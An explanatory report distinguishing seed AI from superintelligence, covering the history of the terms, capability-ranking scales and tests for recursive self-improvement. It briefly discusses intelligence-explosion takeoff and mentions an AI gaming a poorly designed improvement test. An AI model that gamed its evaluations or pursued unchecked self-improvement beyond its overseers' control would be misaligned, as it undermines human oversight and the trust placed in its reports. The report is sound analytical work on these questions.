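# Seed AI and Artificial Superintelligence: How to Tell Them Apart and Estimate the Time Between Them

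## What the two terms mean and why they are confused

A seed AI is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that can improve itself, or build its successor, in ways that increase its ability to make further improvements. An artificial superintelligence (ASI) is an AI that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all intellectual fields. The first term describes a system's ability to advance its own development, while the second describes how capable the system is overall. The two are easy to confuse because the best-known accounts of how superintelligence might arrive begin with a machine that improves itself and end, a short time later, with one that far surpasses humans.

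### The basic vocabulary

Several other terms describe how capable a system is. Limited AI, also called narrow AI, is competent only in a small range of tasks, such as playing chess. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work at about human level. Superintelligence is well above human level. Researchers disagree about where the boundaries between these levels fall.

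Other terms describe how AI improves. AI R&D is the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. It involves inventing training methods, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. It uses human labour and compute, which is the computing hardware and time available for training, running and experimenting on AI. A seed AI does some of this work on itself or its successor. A seed AI that has general intelligence, at any level, is a seed AGI.

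Recursive self-improvement is the loop that may result, in which an AI improves AI and the improved AI is better at making further improvements. A program that rewrites its own code to run a tenth faster, and then finds nothing more to change, has improved itself once. The process becomes recursive only if the faster program is also better at finding the next improvement.

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who coined "seed AI", distinguished weak from strong self-improvement. He used human history as an example of the weak kind. Human knowledge has grown at an accelerating pace, since knowing more makes it easier to learn more, but the brains doing the learning have stayed nearly constant. In strong self-improvement, the gains feed back into the intelligence that produces them. Yudkowsky knew of no natural process that works this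 way.

An intelligence explosion is a large acceleration of AI progress driven by recursive self-improvement. Takeoff is the transition from a stated starting point, such as a seed AI or human-level AI, to superintelligence. A takeoff can be slow, so it does not necessarily involve an intelligence explosion.

### From Turing's lecture to Good's machine

The expectation that machines would overtake people is nearly as old as the electronic computer. In about 1951, the British mathematician Alan Turing gave a lecture, *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* (1951), to a Manchester group called the '51 Society. He thought that once machines had begun to think, they would soon surpass human abilities, but in the lecture he did not base this on machines designing better machines.

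That step came from Irving John Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that once a machine was "good enough", people could use it to design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow.

The most widely quoted version came a few years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would do it better than any person. Since people designed the first such machine, a better designer should be able to design an even better one, which could then do the same. Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first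 ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make. Quotations often stop there, but the full paragraph, reprinted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, adds the condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

The argument includes no timescale. From the fact that a machine designs better than people do, we can't infer how much better its successor will be or how many months the successor will take to build and test. Good separately guessed that someone would more likely than not build the first machine within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's collection of his quotations, but nobody did.

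In Good's 1965 paper, the machine is already far beyond every human being before it designs anything. People have to get it to that point by themselves, and only then do machines take over the designing. The system that starts the self-improvement loop is therefore superintelligent by definition, which matters for the later confusion between the two terms. Good's reasoning shows at most that superhuman ability would be enough to start the loop, not that it is necessary, and the 1959 wording had required much less ability. A machine could be good enough to design a better machine while remaining worse than people at most other things.

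### A seed that starts weak

The term "seed AI" came out of an argument about whether human-level AI would lead immediately to superintelligence. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had revived Good's idea in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which quotes the 1965 definition and treats the creation of superhuman intelligence as central to a coming break in history, the "Singularity". The futurist Max More accepted that human-level AI would arrive at some point, but he doubted that drastically superintelligent machines would immediately follow.

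Yudkowsky thought this was the best objection anyone had raised, and he answered it on an internet mailing list on the evening of 7 September 1998. In his reply, *Human AI to superhuman* (Yudkowsky, 1998), he used "seed AI" for the machine whose path was in dispute. About an hour earlier he had announced *Coding a Transhuman AI* (1998), a long web document that More's challenge had prompted. It had a section on seed AIs, and one of its alternative titles was "The Art of Seed AIs".

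These two mailing list posts show that the term "seed AI" was coined by 1998, earlier than the date a reader is likely to find. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), a chronology of the field's definitions, lists the term under 2007, when *Levels of Organization* appeared in a book, although that essay carries a 2002 copyright notice. A date of about 2001 would fit *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a longer work that also discusses seed AI.

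Yudkowsky claimed in *Re: AI* (1999) that he had invented the term "seed AI". Another member of the list replied that he had seen a thread on "seed AI" elsewhere about eight months before, and had taken it for a flashy name for artificial life. Yudkowsky answered in *Re: seed AI* (1999) that he had published the term earlier than that, though others might have reinvented it with another meaning. No rival claimant has a recorded use from before September 1998, so crediting Yudkowsky looks sound, though the case rests partly on his own word.

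The 1999 message describes a seed AI as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses the added intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it reaches the limits of its hardware or becomes able to build nanotechnology. *Levels of Organization* defines it more briefly as an AI "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement".

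Neither definition requires the system to be intelligent at the outset. Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, described the seed as "initially dumber than human", and the later essay explained that a young seed AI can therefore understand only small pieces of itself. Its programmers have to give it simple measures of success for each piece, and they make nearly all the important improvements themselves. Yudkowsky warned against hoping that an unintelligent core could make itself intelligent through exponential growth. The strong form of the loop would appear only after the system had gained significant general intelligence, most of which people would have to build.

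*The Plan to Singularity* named Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, as the best example of a seed AI so far. Eurisko worked with rules of thumb and could modify those rules as it ran. It produced some original results in game-playing and computer chip design, but nobody would have called it superhuman in general, so the example shows how far from superintelligence a candidate seed AI could be. Yudkowsky was applying the term loosely, or at least as a matter of degree, since it is hard to see how Eurisko "understood its own source code" in the sense of the 1999 message.

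The reply to More, the earliest known discussion of the term "seed AI", separates the two ideas in another way, by allowing that a seed AI might stop improving. Yudkowsky expected a bottleneck and then a sharp jump past human level. But he also described a seed AI that reaches human-equivalent ability and, with no extra computing power and no better design than its creators could give it, stays there for years (ten at most, he guessed). During that time, the world would have a seed AI but no superintelligence.

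### How the two became one story

Yudkowsky also helped blur the distinction. He told the mailing list that the whole point of seed AI was to attain transhuman intelligence, and the document that introduced seed AIs at length had *Transhuman AI* in its title. When readers are interested in something because of what it is supposed to become, they tend to confuse the names of the two.

The standard definition of superintelligence comes from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Katja Grace's summary in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014) describes a superintelligence as any intellect that thinks far better than humans do "in virtually all domains of interest". This definition covers only performance, not how the intellect came to exist or whether it can change itself. The book considers several routes besides AI, including the detailed copying of a human brain into software,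 biological enhancement, and networks of people and machines. Grace's summary separately defines a seed AI as "a modest AI" that can bootstrap itself into an impressive one by improving its own architecture.

The definitions were distinct, but the narrative around them caused the confusion. Five years before the book, *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009), a short essay for a general audience, described the whole sequence in one paragraph. A sufficiently advanced and easily modified machine, the seed AI, makes a smarter version of itself. The smarter version repeats the process, each cycle runs faster than the last, and radical superintelligence arrives within "weeks, hours". This seed is already at roughly human level at the start, which removes the long early period of weakness that Yudkowsky had described. The fast version is the more memorable one, although Bostrom presented it as one type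 of scenario and allowed for a more gradual transition a few lines later.

If a seed AI became a superintelligence within days or weeks, confusing the terms would be harmless, because there would be little use for two words. Anyone who treats them as interchangeable is therefore assuming, without argument, that the transition is fast. If it takes decades, many seed AIs of very uneven ability could exist long before any superintelligence.

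Definitions of AGI have added to the confusion, because early writers often built self-improvement into the concept. Voss (2002), in *Essentials of general intelligence*, required an AGI to be able to improve its own cognitive ability through self-directed learning. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, in their preface to *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), which includes both Voss's and Yudkowsky's essays, loosely described AGI systems as having a reasonable degree of self-understanding. Conversely, the current entry on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, defines a seed AI as an AGI that recursively rewrites its own source code without human intervention. That definition excludes limited programs and systems whose programmers still do most of the improving, such as Yudkowsky's young seed. According to the entry, no seed AIs are known to exist. Yudkowsky's use of Eurisko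 as an example shows how much that claim depends on the definition.

"Recursive self-improvement" has a similar problem. In June 2026 Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic reserved the phrase for an AI that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and wrote that "we are not there yet". Writing separately the same month, Clark distinguished this "maximalist" sense from a "prosaic" one, in which AI compounds the productivity of the laboratories that build it. Cunningham quotes both. Two people using different senses can agree on every fact about a laboratory and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun there. The prosaic sense is closer to Yudkowsky's early stages, when people and machine share the work. Even the maximalist sense concerns only AI development and does not require the system to surpass people at law, medicine or diplomacy.

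### Telling them apart

Two hypothetical programs illustrate the difference. The first is a mediocre programmer and useless at nearly everything else, but it can find and repair small faults in the code that governs its own learning, and each repair makes it slightly better at finding the next fault. The second program outperforms the best human experts in virtually every intellectual field, from mathematics to negotiation. Its owners have locked its code, so it answers their questions but never alters itself, and it has no part in building any other AI.

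The first program is a seed AI and is nowhere near superintelligence. It may never get near it if it runs out of faults it can fix. The second is a superintelligence, but nothing in its daily operation improves any AI. It is superhuman today whether or not it could design a better machine. Good would have pointed out that it surely could if its owners let it, and he may well be right.

Anyone who reads that a new AI is "self-improving", or that superintelligence is close, can therefore ask three questions. How capable is the system, and over how wide a range of intellectual work? Does it improve its own ability to improve, or has it only become better at some other task? If it does improve that ability, how long would it take to reach superintelligence from its present level?

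## Ranking an AI as limited, general or superintelligent

Before looking at an AI's results, anyone ranking it by capability has to choose which fields of intellectual work to count, which people to compare it with, and how reliably it must succeed. The AI is then limited if it meets the human standard in only a few fields, an AGI if it does so across roughly the full range, and superintelligent if it far outperforms even the best people in virtually every field.

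Some systems could fall between these three tiers. One might discuss almost any subject but still be worse than a typical adult at several kinds of thinking. Another might be slightly better than the best experts at everything, which is more than AGI requires but short of the wide margin that defines superintelligence. Researchers have proposed finer scales to cover such cases.

### Finer scales

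The best known of these comes from Google DeepMind. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) ranks systems by both performance and generality. Performance mostly means the share of skilled adults that a system outperforms. Generality is either narrow or general.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems in 2023 | General systems in 2023 |
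|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | Chatbots such as ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Image generators such as DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (the board game Go) | None |
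| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | Stockfish (chess), AlphaFold (protein structures) | None; this would be ASI |

The scale also has a Level 0 for software that involves no AI, and a later version of the paper renamed Level 4 "Exceptional". The scale is based on capabilities, not the processes behind them, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary. It rates a system on what it could do, even if no one has deployed it. A general system doesn't need physical skills, but it must be able to do some "metacognitive" tasks, such as learning new skills or knowing when to ask a person for clarification.

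The top level is easier to reach than superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, because a system only has to outperform everyone by some margin, however small. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers used the term AI+ for AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ for AI at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. A Level 5 general system would be AI+ but might be far from AI++.

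Percentiles can't show how far a system is above people, since the scale ends once the system outperforms everyone. Measuring that distance takes a scale with no ceiling, such as the Elo ratings used in chess. A player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about 91% of the available points in their games, however high the ratings are. General intelligence has no agreed equivalent, which is also a problem for the growth models used to calculate the length of a takeoff.

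Bostrom's definitions of superintelligence vary in strength. Besides the standard one, his 2014 book has a version that requires a superintelligence to greatly outperform the best current human minds across many very general domains. This version demands less breadth than the standard one but compares the AI with more capable people. In *The Transhumanist FAQ* (2003), he also described a distinction between weak superintelligence, which is a human-like intellect running faster, and strong superintelligence, which is smarter in quality as well. He noted that speeding up a dog's brain would not produce a human intellect.

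The book develops this into three forms:

- A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom's example is a software copy of a brain that runs 10,000 times faster than the original and could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing mind or organisation across many general domains.
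- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as people are smarter than other animals.

Bostrom argued that any one of these forms could eventually develop the technology to create the other two. The collective form complicates ranking, though. If a company runs a million copies of a human-level AI that work well together, each copy is an AGI, but the group may be a superintelligence. A ranking therefore has to specify whether it applies to one copy or to the group.

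### Choosing the fields

Some definitions of AGI count only paid work. OpenAI's 2018 charter, for example, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such a definition is relevant to employers and governments, but the work it covers changes with the economy. A system could also meet it while lacking many abilities that nearly everyone has, as long as few jobs depend on them.

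*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes ten domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities based on a century of intelligence testing. The domains include general knowledge, mathematics, working memory and visual processing. Each is worth 10 points, and a system needs all 100 to count as AGI. The definition leaves out physical skills and specialised professional knowledge.

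OpenAI's GPT-4, a language model from 2023, scored 27%, and its 2025 successor, GPT-5, scored 57%. GPT-5's scores varied widely between abilities, a profile researchers call "jagged". It earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 4 out of 10 for visual processing, and zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning and retaining new information.

How to combine the scores matters as much as which fields to include. With an average, strength in one field makes up for weakness in another. A system with full marks in nine domains and zero in memory storage would score 90%, even though it could not remember anything it had learned the day before. The opposite approach is to use the lowest score, which for GPT-5 would be zero. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) uses a version of this rule. It scores a system on each family of abilities, such as reasoning or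 memory, by its worst result on any set of tests in that family, and the system must pass a threshold in every family to reach a given level. This prevents strong results from making up for a weak one, but a single badly designed test can then keep a system's entire ranking low.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's successor to the Levels of AGI, divides thinking into ten faculties and scores each separately instead of giving a single total. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. For each faculty, testers find the percentage of a human sample that the system outperforms. In the resulting profile, a score below the median on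 even one faculty counts as a significant weakness.

Most people are not above the median on all ten faculties, so a system that was would be more consistently able than a typical adult. If the faculties varied independently from person to person, only about one person in 1,000 (1 in 2 to the tenth power) would meet this standard. The real share is higher because human abilities tend to go together. The standard is demanding for AGI, but it seems a reasonable way to measure breadth when unevenness is the main worry.

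Because of this unevenness, testers also can't safely infer a system's ability in one field from its results in another, or assume that it finds the same things hard as people do. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) compared students' and AI models' marks on 18 exams from Vietnam's 2025 national examinations. Students found mathematics the hardest, averaging 4.78 out of 10, but the model Qwen3.5-27B scored 10. Across all 18 exams, the correlation between the students' difficulty ranking and that model's was 0.04, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. For two other models it was 0.02 and 0.35, and none of the three results was statistically significant. We usually expect a person who does well on the hardest exam to cope with the easier ones, but testers have to check whether an AI can.

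Breadth is also a matter of degree. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) replaced the choice between narrow and general with levels of generality. At the fourth level, an agent can operate successfully across most human cognitive domains. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such criteria, there are five levels, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel introduced them because they objected to the two-way split. Their approach suits current language models, which are clearly broader than a chess program but may still lack whole areas of human ability.

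Skill at AI research belongs on the list of fields, since it is intellectual work like any other, but actual self-improvement does not. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) mixes the two by placing "Self-Improving AI" on a level below "Baby AGI". To reach that level, a system must keep getting better in at least one domain for seven consecutive days, among other conditions. A superintelligence that never changes could not reach it, while a much weaker program might.

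### Choosing the people

The same performance can earn very different percentiles depending on the comparison group. A translation program might be better than 95% of all adults, most of whom can't translate at all, and still worse than nearly every professional translator. Morris and colleagues therefore compared AI with skilled adults. Burnell and colleagues preferred a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, to capture the range of ordinary human ability. Their sample is useful for identifying AGI, but it probably contains few of the world's best scientists or negotiators. They warned that even a system at the 99th percentile on every faculty would need further scrutiny.

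A human baseline can also be unreliable because too few people took the test. SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning and trick questions, has a human baseline of 83.7%, based on nine people. Anthropic's model Claude Fable scored 81.9%. SimpleBench's statement that people outperform every model tested has since been crossed out. With so few participants, the 1.8-point gap is weak evidence that the model does worse than the average person.

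The ranking also depends on whether an AI is compared with one person or with humanity as a whole. Hendrycks and colleagues based their definition of AGI on what a well-educated individual can usually do, and explicitly excluded the combined skills of all such people. A stricter standard would require an AGI to match a competent professional in every occupation, which no human can do. Much of the disagreement about whether AGI already exists could come from this difference.

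The standard may also move over time. A mathematician with an AI assistant can do more than the same person could do alone in 2014, when Bostrom wrote his definition. If we compare each new AI with people who are free to use it, it may never greatly exceed them, because they can hand it the task. A fixed standard, such as the best people of a given year working without AI, avoids this problem, but the comparison gradually stops reflecting real workplaces, where people use the latest tools. Burnell and colleagues recommended giving the people and the AI the same tools. For judging when superintelligence has arrived, the fixed standard is better because it doesn't change with each new model.

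Tools also complicate ranking an AI. Burnell and colleagues argued for testing the whole system, including any built-in tools, because that is what people actually use. They acknowledged the drawback that a model then appears more intelligent when someone builds better software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Some tests also stop measuring what they should, as when a history quiz meant to test memory is given to a system that can look up historical events online.

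### Deciding how reliable the system must be

A test result usually shows how often a system is right on a single try. This can hide a lot of inconsistency, as Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found in *Humanity's First Exam*. The Google team wrote 544 prompts that are easy for people, such as asking how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam. The prompts come in families of four, each with a starting prompt and three close variations. The team kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five AI models got it wrong at least once in four tries.

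They then tested 18 models. The best five answered between 96% and 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, and could solve every family with repeated tries. But on average they solved only 85.8% of families consistently, across repeated tries and all the variations in a family. The best of the five, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. At the other extreme, one of the 18 models had a gap of 80 percentage points between what it could solve with repeated tries and what it solved consistently.

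Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with problems involving text and symbols. The team chose questions that models had failed, so the results don't measure how often a model makes mistakes in ordinary use. People make careless errors too, and a fair ranking would apply the same rule to people and AIs.

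Small error rates matter most in long tasks. If a system gets each step right 97% of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets 20 steps in a row right is 0.97 to the power of 20, or about 54%. A system that detects and corrects its mistakes will do better. In some fields, occasional success is enough. A mathematician can run a model 100 times, use a proof checker to reject 99 failed attempts, and keep the one correct proof. It makes sense to require more consistency where errors are harmful or hard to detect than where results are easy to check.

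### Learning and competence

Even with these choices settled, a ranking based on performance may leave out part of what people mean by intelligence. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the technologist Eric Drexler objected that definitions of superintelligence since Good's have confused learning with competence. We call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, although she can't yet do much, and an expert intelligent because of what he can already do, even if he has stopped learning. Learning and competence are routinely separate in AI, since developers can train a system and then deploy a copy that learns nothing further.

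This had practical importance for Drexler, who thought AI might reach superhuman competence through many separate services that continuing research and development would produce and improve. The learning would happen during research and development, and each finished service could be fixed and limited. Suppose a company could train an expert system for any new field within a week. Each product would be limited AI, but the company's whole operation could do almost anything after a short delay. Whether the AI counts as general again depends on whether we rank the individual products or the whole operation.

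One reply is to include learning among the fields. Burnell and colleagues list learning as a faculty, and the memory storage domain of Hendrycks and colleagues covers much of the same ability. This deals with the worst cases, since a system that can't learn would no longer pass as AGI. But it still treats learning as one ability among ten, even though learning affects how all the others will change. Two systems with the same competence today could be in different tiers a year from now if only one of them learns on the job. It is therefore better to base the tier on present competence and report separately how quickly the system masters an unfamiliar field.

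### "Super Intelligence" in the US government

Since September 2026, the US government has used "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, whatever its tier. President Trump's executive order of 29 September, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order takes its definition from the existing law on AI, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026). That law covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set, which would include an email spam filter.

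The order doesn't change existing laws or regulations, but it asks for a proposal for a new legal definition of Super Intelligence. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that both "Super Intelligence" and "artificial intelligence" appear on the websites of the State Department and the Department of Energy. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". For now, "Super Intelligence" in a federal document means AI, regardless of how capable the system is.

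### Ranking a chess engine and a frontier model

Stockfish, a free chess program, is clearly limited AI, or "superhuman narrow AI" on the scale of Morris and colleagues. It plays chess better than every human, including world champions, and so consistently that no reasonable reliability rule would change that result. But it can't write a letter or add up a bill, and across the full range of intellectual work it falls below an unskilled person in nearly every field. Getting better at chess would therefore not move it into another tier.

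GPT-6.2 Astra is harder, because each of the choices affects the answer. The table gives a judgement for four combinations.

| Fields | People | Reliability | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most intellectual work done in text | Typical adult | Usually right | AGI |
| All ten faculties, including vision and learning | Typical adult | Usually right | Uncertain; possibly AGI |
| All ten faculties | Well-educated adult | Consistently right | Broad, but short of AGI |
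| Virtually all intellectual fields | Best people, by a wide margin | Usually right | Not superintelligence |

The first row reflects how well the best models now perform in knowledge, mathematics and programming. Kelly and colleagues list formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, among AI's recent achievements. A typical adult could not produce or even follow such work. Strength in fields like this is not enough to make a model superintelligent, because the definition covers "virtually all" fields.

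The second row is uncertain because of vision and learning. Astra's results on Humanity's First Exam are good, but those prompts test only elementary skills. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage in 2025, and a newer model may do better. Burnell and colleagues noted in March 2026 that many systems still learned only during training or within a single conversation. They also found large gaps in the available tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, so a full profile would need tests that did not yet exist.

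Under the third row's stricter rule, even a few inconsistent answers to easy questions count against the model. The last row is the clearest, because a system that sometimes miscounts objects in a picture does not greatly exceed the best people in virtually every field, no matter how many theorems it proves. Astra is therefore best described as a broad system around the lower boundary of AGI, with some abilities far above human level.

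## Testing whether a system is a seed AI

A capability ranking doesn't show whether a system is a seed AI. GPT-6.2 Astra would rank around the lower boundary of AGI whether or not it had any part in building the next model. To find out if a system is a seed AI, a tester can ask four questions in order:

1. What changes: the system's prompts and tools, its code, its weights, its training process or its chips?
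2. Who drives the change?
3. Does the change make the system better at producing further changes?
4. Could the process continue without people?

A system is a seed AI if it helps devise changes to itself or a successor and becomes better at devising them as a result. A system that changes neither itself nor a successor does not qualify, however capable it is, and neither does one that only carries out changes people have already worked out. The better a seed AI could do this work without people, the more mature it is.

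The tester also has to decide what "the system" includes. It could be a trained model alone, the model and the software around it, or a company's whole development operation. A model that writes training code for its successor doesn't alter itself by doing so, but the operation it belongs to may be improving quickly.

### What changes

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) sorts self-improving language models by the layer that changes: the prompt (the text the model works from), its memory or store of learned skills, its weights (the numbers that training adjusts, which determine how the model responds), or its scaffolding code (the ordinary software that runs the model and gives it tools). *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) also includes hardware.

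The layers differ in how much they can contribute and how quickly. A new prompt takes seconds to write, but researchers dispute whether such changes give a model new abilities or only bring out those it already had. By contrast, Turchin and Denkenberger guessed that specialised chips could make an AI 100 to 1,000 times faster, but manufacturing them would take at least a month, and the AI would need money and access to a chip factory.

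A change also has to last beyond the current task. A model that criticises and rewrites its own essay improves that essay, but it is no better at writing the next one. The survey *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates this kind of revision from persistent improvement, in which the system keeps the change for later tasks.

Learning is harder to classify. Turchin and Denkenberger note that definitions of self-improving AI typically leave it out, because most narrow AI systems learn. But in a neural network, learning is much the same as changing the program, since both alter the weights. A tester can count learning as a change and use the later questions to rule out ordinary learning.

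### Who drives the change

Liu and colleagues write one round of improvement as a formula:

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ)

Here Xₖ is version k of whatever is changing, such as a model or its tools. Φₖ is the feedback, the evidence about how well that version works. Iₖ is the improver, the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes to produce the next version, Xₖ₊₁.

People or AI can do each of these jobs, so both often drive a change together. For example, an AI might propose ten changes to a training method, an automatic test written by people might score them, and an engineer might pick one.

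It is easy to overlook the test used to judge whether a change to the system is an improvement. Zhang and colleagues found that even the most sophisticated self-improving systems depend on external benchmarks and on criteria that people designed. An AI might do all the editing and still rely on people to define "better". If the test is poor, the AI may become very good at passing it without becoming more useful.

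### Weak and strong self-improvement

The third question is based on Yudkowsky's distinction between weak and strong self-improvement. He divided a self-improving process into an improver and the content it works on. In weak self-improvement, the improver stays roughly constant while the content grows. His examples included human culture and human evolution. Natural selection did not become smarter as our ancestors did, but each adaptation for language or intelligence made others possible. In strong self-improvement, the improver also improves, so I changes along with X in the formula.

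A program might build a library of useful routines by combining old ones in pairs. With 10 routines it has 45 pairs to try, and with 20 it has 190, so the library may grow faster and faster. This is weak self-improvement because the program itself never changes. It becomes strong if the program uses routines from the library to rewrite its own search method, and the new method finds good combinations that the old one missed.

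Accelerating progress doesn't prove strong self-improvement, and slow progress doesn't rule it out. Yudkowsky pointed out that a strong self-improvement process starting from a very weak intelligence might not even grow exponentially at first. The tester therefore has to examine the system making the improvements instead of the growth curve.

Even a large gain in performance does not show that a system is a seed AI. Turchin and Denkenberger cite AlphaZero, a game-playing program that Google DeepMind trained by having it play against itself. It surpassed the best human players within hours, without any recursive self-improvement. Training made it much better at its games but no better at designing learning methods.

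A direct test would have the old and new versions of a system each try to improve the same AI, with the same compute, time and human help. If the new version produced the larger improvement, the system would have become better at improving AI. The controls are necessary because a laboratory that doubles its compute between versions may make faster progress even if the system is no better at improving AI. Liu and colleagues similarly warn that a system can keep producing better agents while its method of updating them stays fixed.

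Such tests need many trials, because small gains are hard to distinguish from luck. According to Turchin and Denkenberger, a chess programmer who expects a new version to be 1% better needs more than 10,000 games to confirm it, which takes about a day on a home computer. Their example is a score of 5,050 wins to 4,950. If we ignore draws, a new version that was no better would get at least that lead about one time in six, so 10,000 games is too few. Reducing the chance to about one in 40 takes nearly 40,000 games. When the job is improving an AI, each trial is a research project instead of a game, so testers can probably detect only large gains.

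Writers also use the labels differently. Zhang and colleagues adopt a scale by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Its lowest level is mere self-modification, as when a computer virus alters its code to avoid detection. The next is "weak" recursive self-improvement, which raises performance within a fixed framework and brings diminishing returns. After that comes the "strong" kind, which improves the ability to improve. Zhang and colleagues place virtually all current language models at the weak level, which is not recursive under this report's definition.

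### Whether the process needs people

Even a system that improves its own ability to improve may soon stop improving. In Yudkowsky's account, once an AI has improved one of its components, it is partly the cause of that component, so if it later becomes more intelligent for any reason, it may be able to improve the component again. This second round need not lead to a third, and if the AI has taken over only a few small components, its programmers will still account for most of the progress. Yudkowsky used the term "open-ended self-improvement" for the point at which an AI no longer needs its programmers, because by the time it has used up the improvements it can see, it has become intelligent enough to see new ones.

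The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to measure dependence on people: consider what would happen to a sector if the people, or the AIs, were gone. Cunningham quotes three of her milestones, from 2026:

- **Adequacy:** AIs can just barely produce the sector's output without any people.
- **Parity:** losing the AIs would slow progress more than losing all the people.
- **Supremacy:** the sector would become more productive without people.

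Suppose an AI laboratory makes 100 units of progress a year. If it would make 5 units without its staff and 60 without its AIs, it has reached adequacy but not parity. If it would make 50 without its staff and 30 without its AIs, it has passed parity. It reaches supremacy only when it would make more than 100 units without its staff, perhaps because waiting for human decisions has become the main delay. A company is unlikely to test this by removing all its staff from their work, but it could remove them from a single project.

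People may also stay involved by choice. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* said the company aimed to build an automated AI researcher and to find ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop. A tester should therefore ask whether the process could continue without people, because whether it actually does depends partly on company policy.

### Yudkowsky's stages

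Yudkowsky thought that describing a seed AI's progress precisely required several separate ratings. He divided three of them into four stages, which he called epochs.

| Stage | Understanding of code | Self-improvement | Share of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transforms code without changing the underlying algorithm | Applies a few rigid routines until they find nothing more | Helps programmers no more than an ordinary compiler does |
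| 2 | Changes algorithms to suit simple ideas about their purpose | Searches for improvements, but each further gain costs far more computing | Improves a few components without noticeably speeding up the project |
| 3 | Can invent and test new algorithms, though not necessarily good ones | Sees many possible improvements, but only its programmers can open up new kinds | Does significant work, while people's creativity drives nearly all overall progress |
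| 4 | Can invent a process that adds to its intelligence in a new way | Sometimes becomes intelligent enough to see new kinds of improvement | Makes the same kinds of improvement as people, who are better at it or have more time |

An AI can be at different stages in different columns. For example, it might understand code well but contribute little because it runs slowly.

A fourth rating covers overall intelligence. A tool-level AI follows direct instructions or learns within one domain. A prehuman AI has some mind-like behaviour, but its intelligence doesn't cover a significant part of the human range. An infrahuman AI has the same basic kind of intelligence as people but is substantially weaker overall, though it may excel in a few areas. Yudkowsky suggested testing for the infrahuman level by asking whether people who talk to the AI recognise a mind at the other end.

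People dominate the work at every stage in the table. Yudkowsky noted that the obvious next stages were an AI that contributes as much as its programmers and then one that contributes more, but he left them out because AI researchers generally considered the subject taboo.

He expected programmers to dominate the early stages because a young seed AI understands little of itself, so self-improvement helps least when the project most needs help. He concluded that recursion is a consequence of seed AI, "not a cheap way to achieve AI". He did not say how long the early stages would last, and wrote that nobody knew where open-ended self-improvement would begin.

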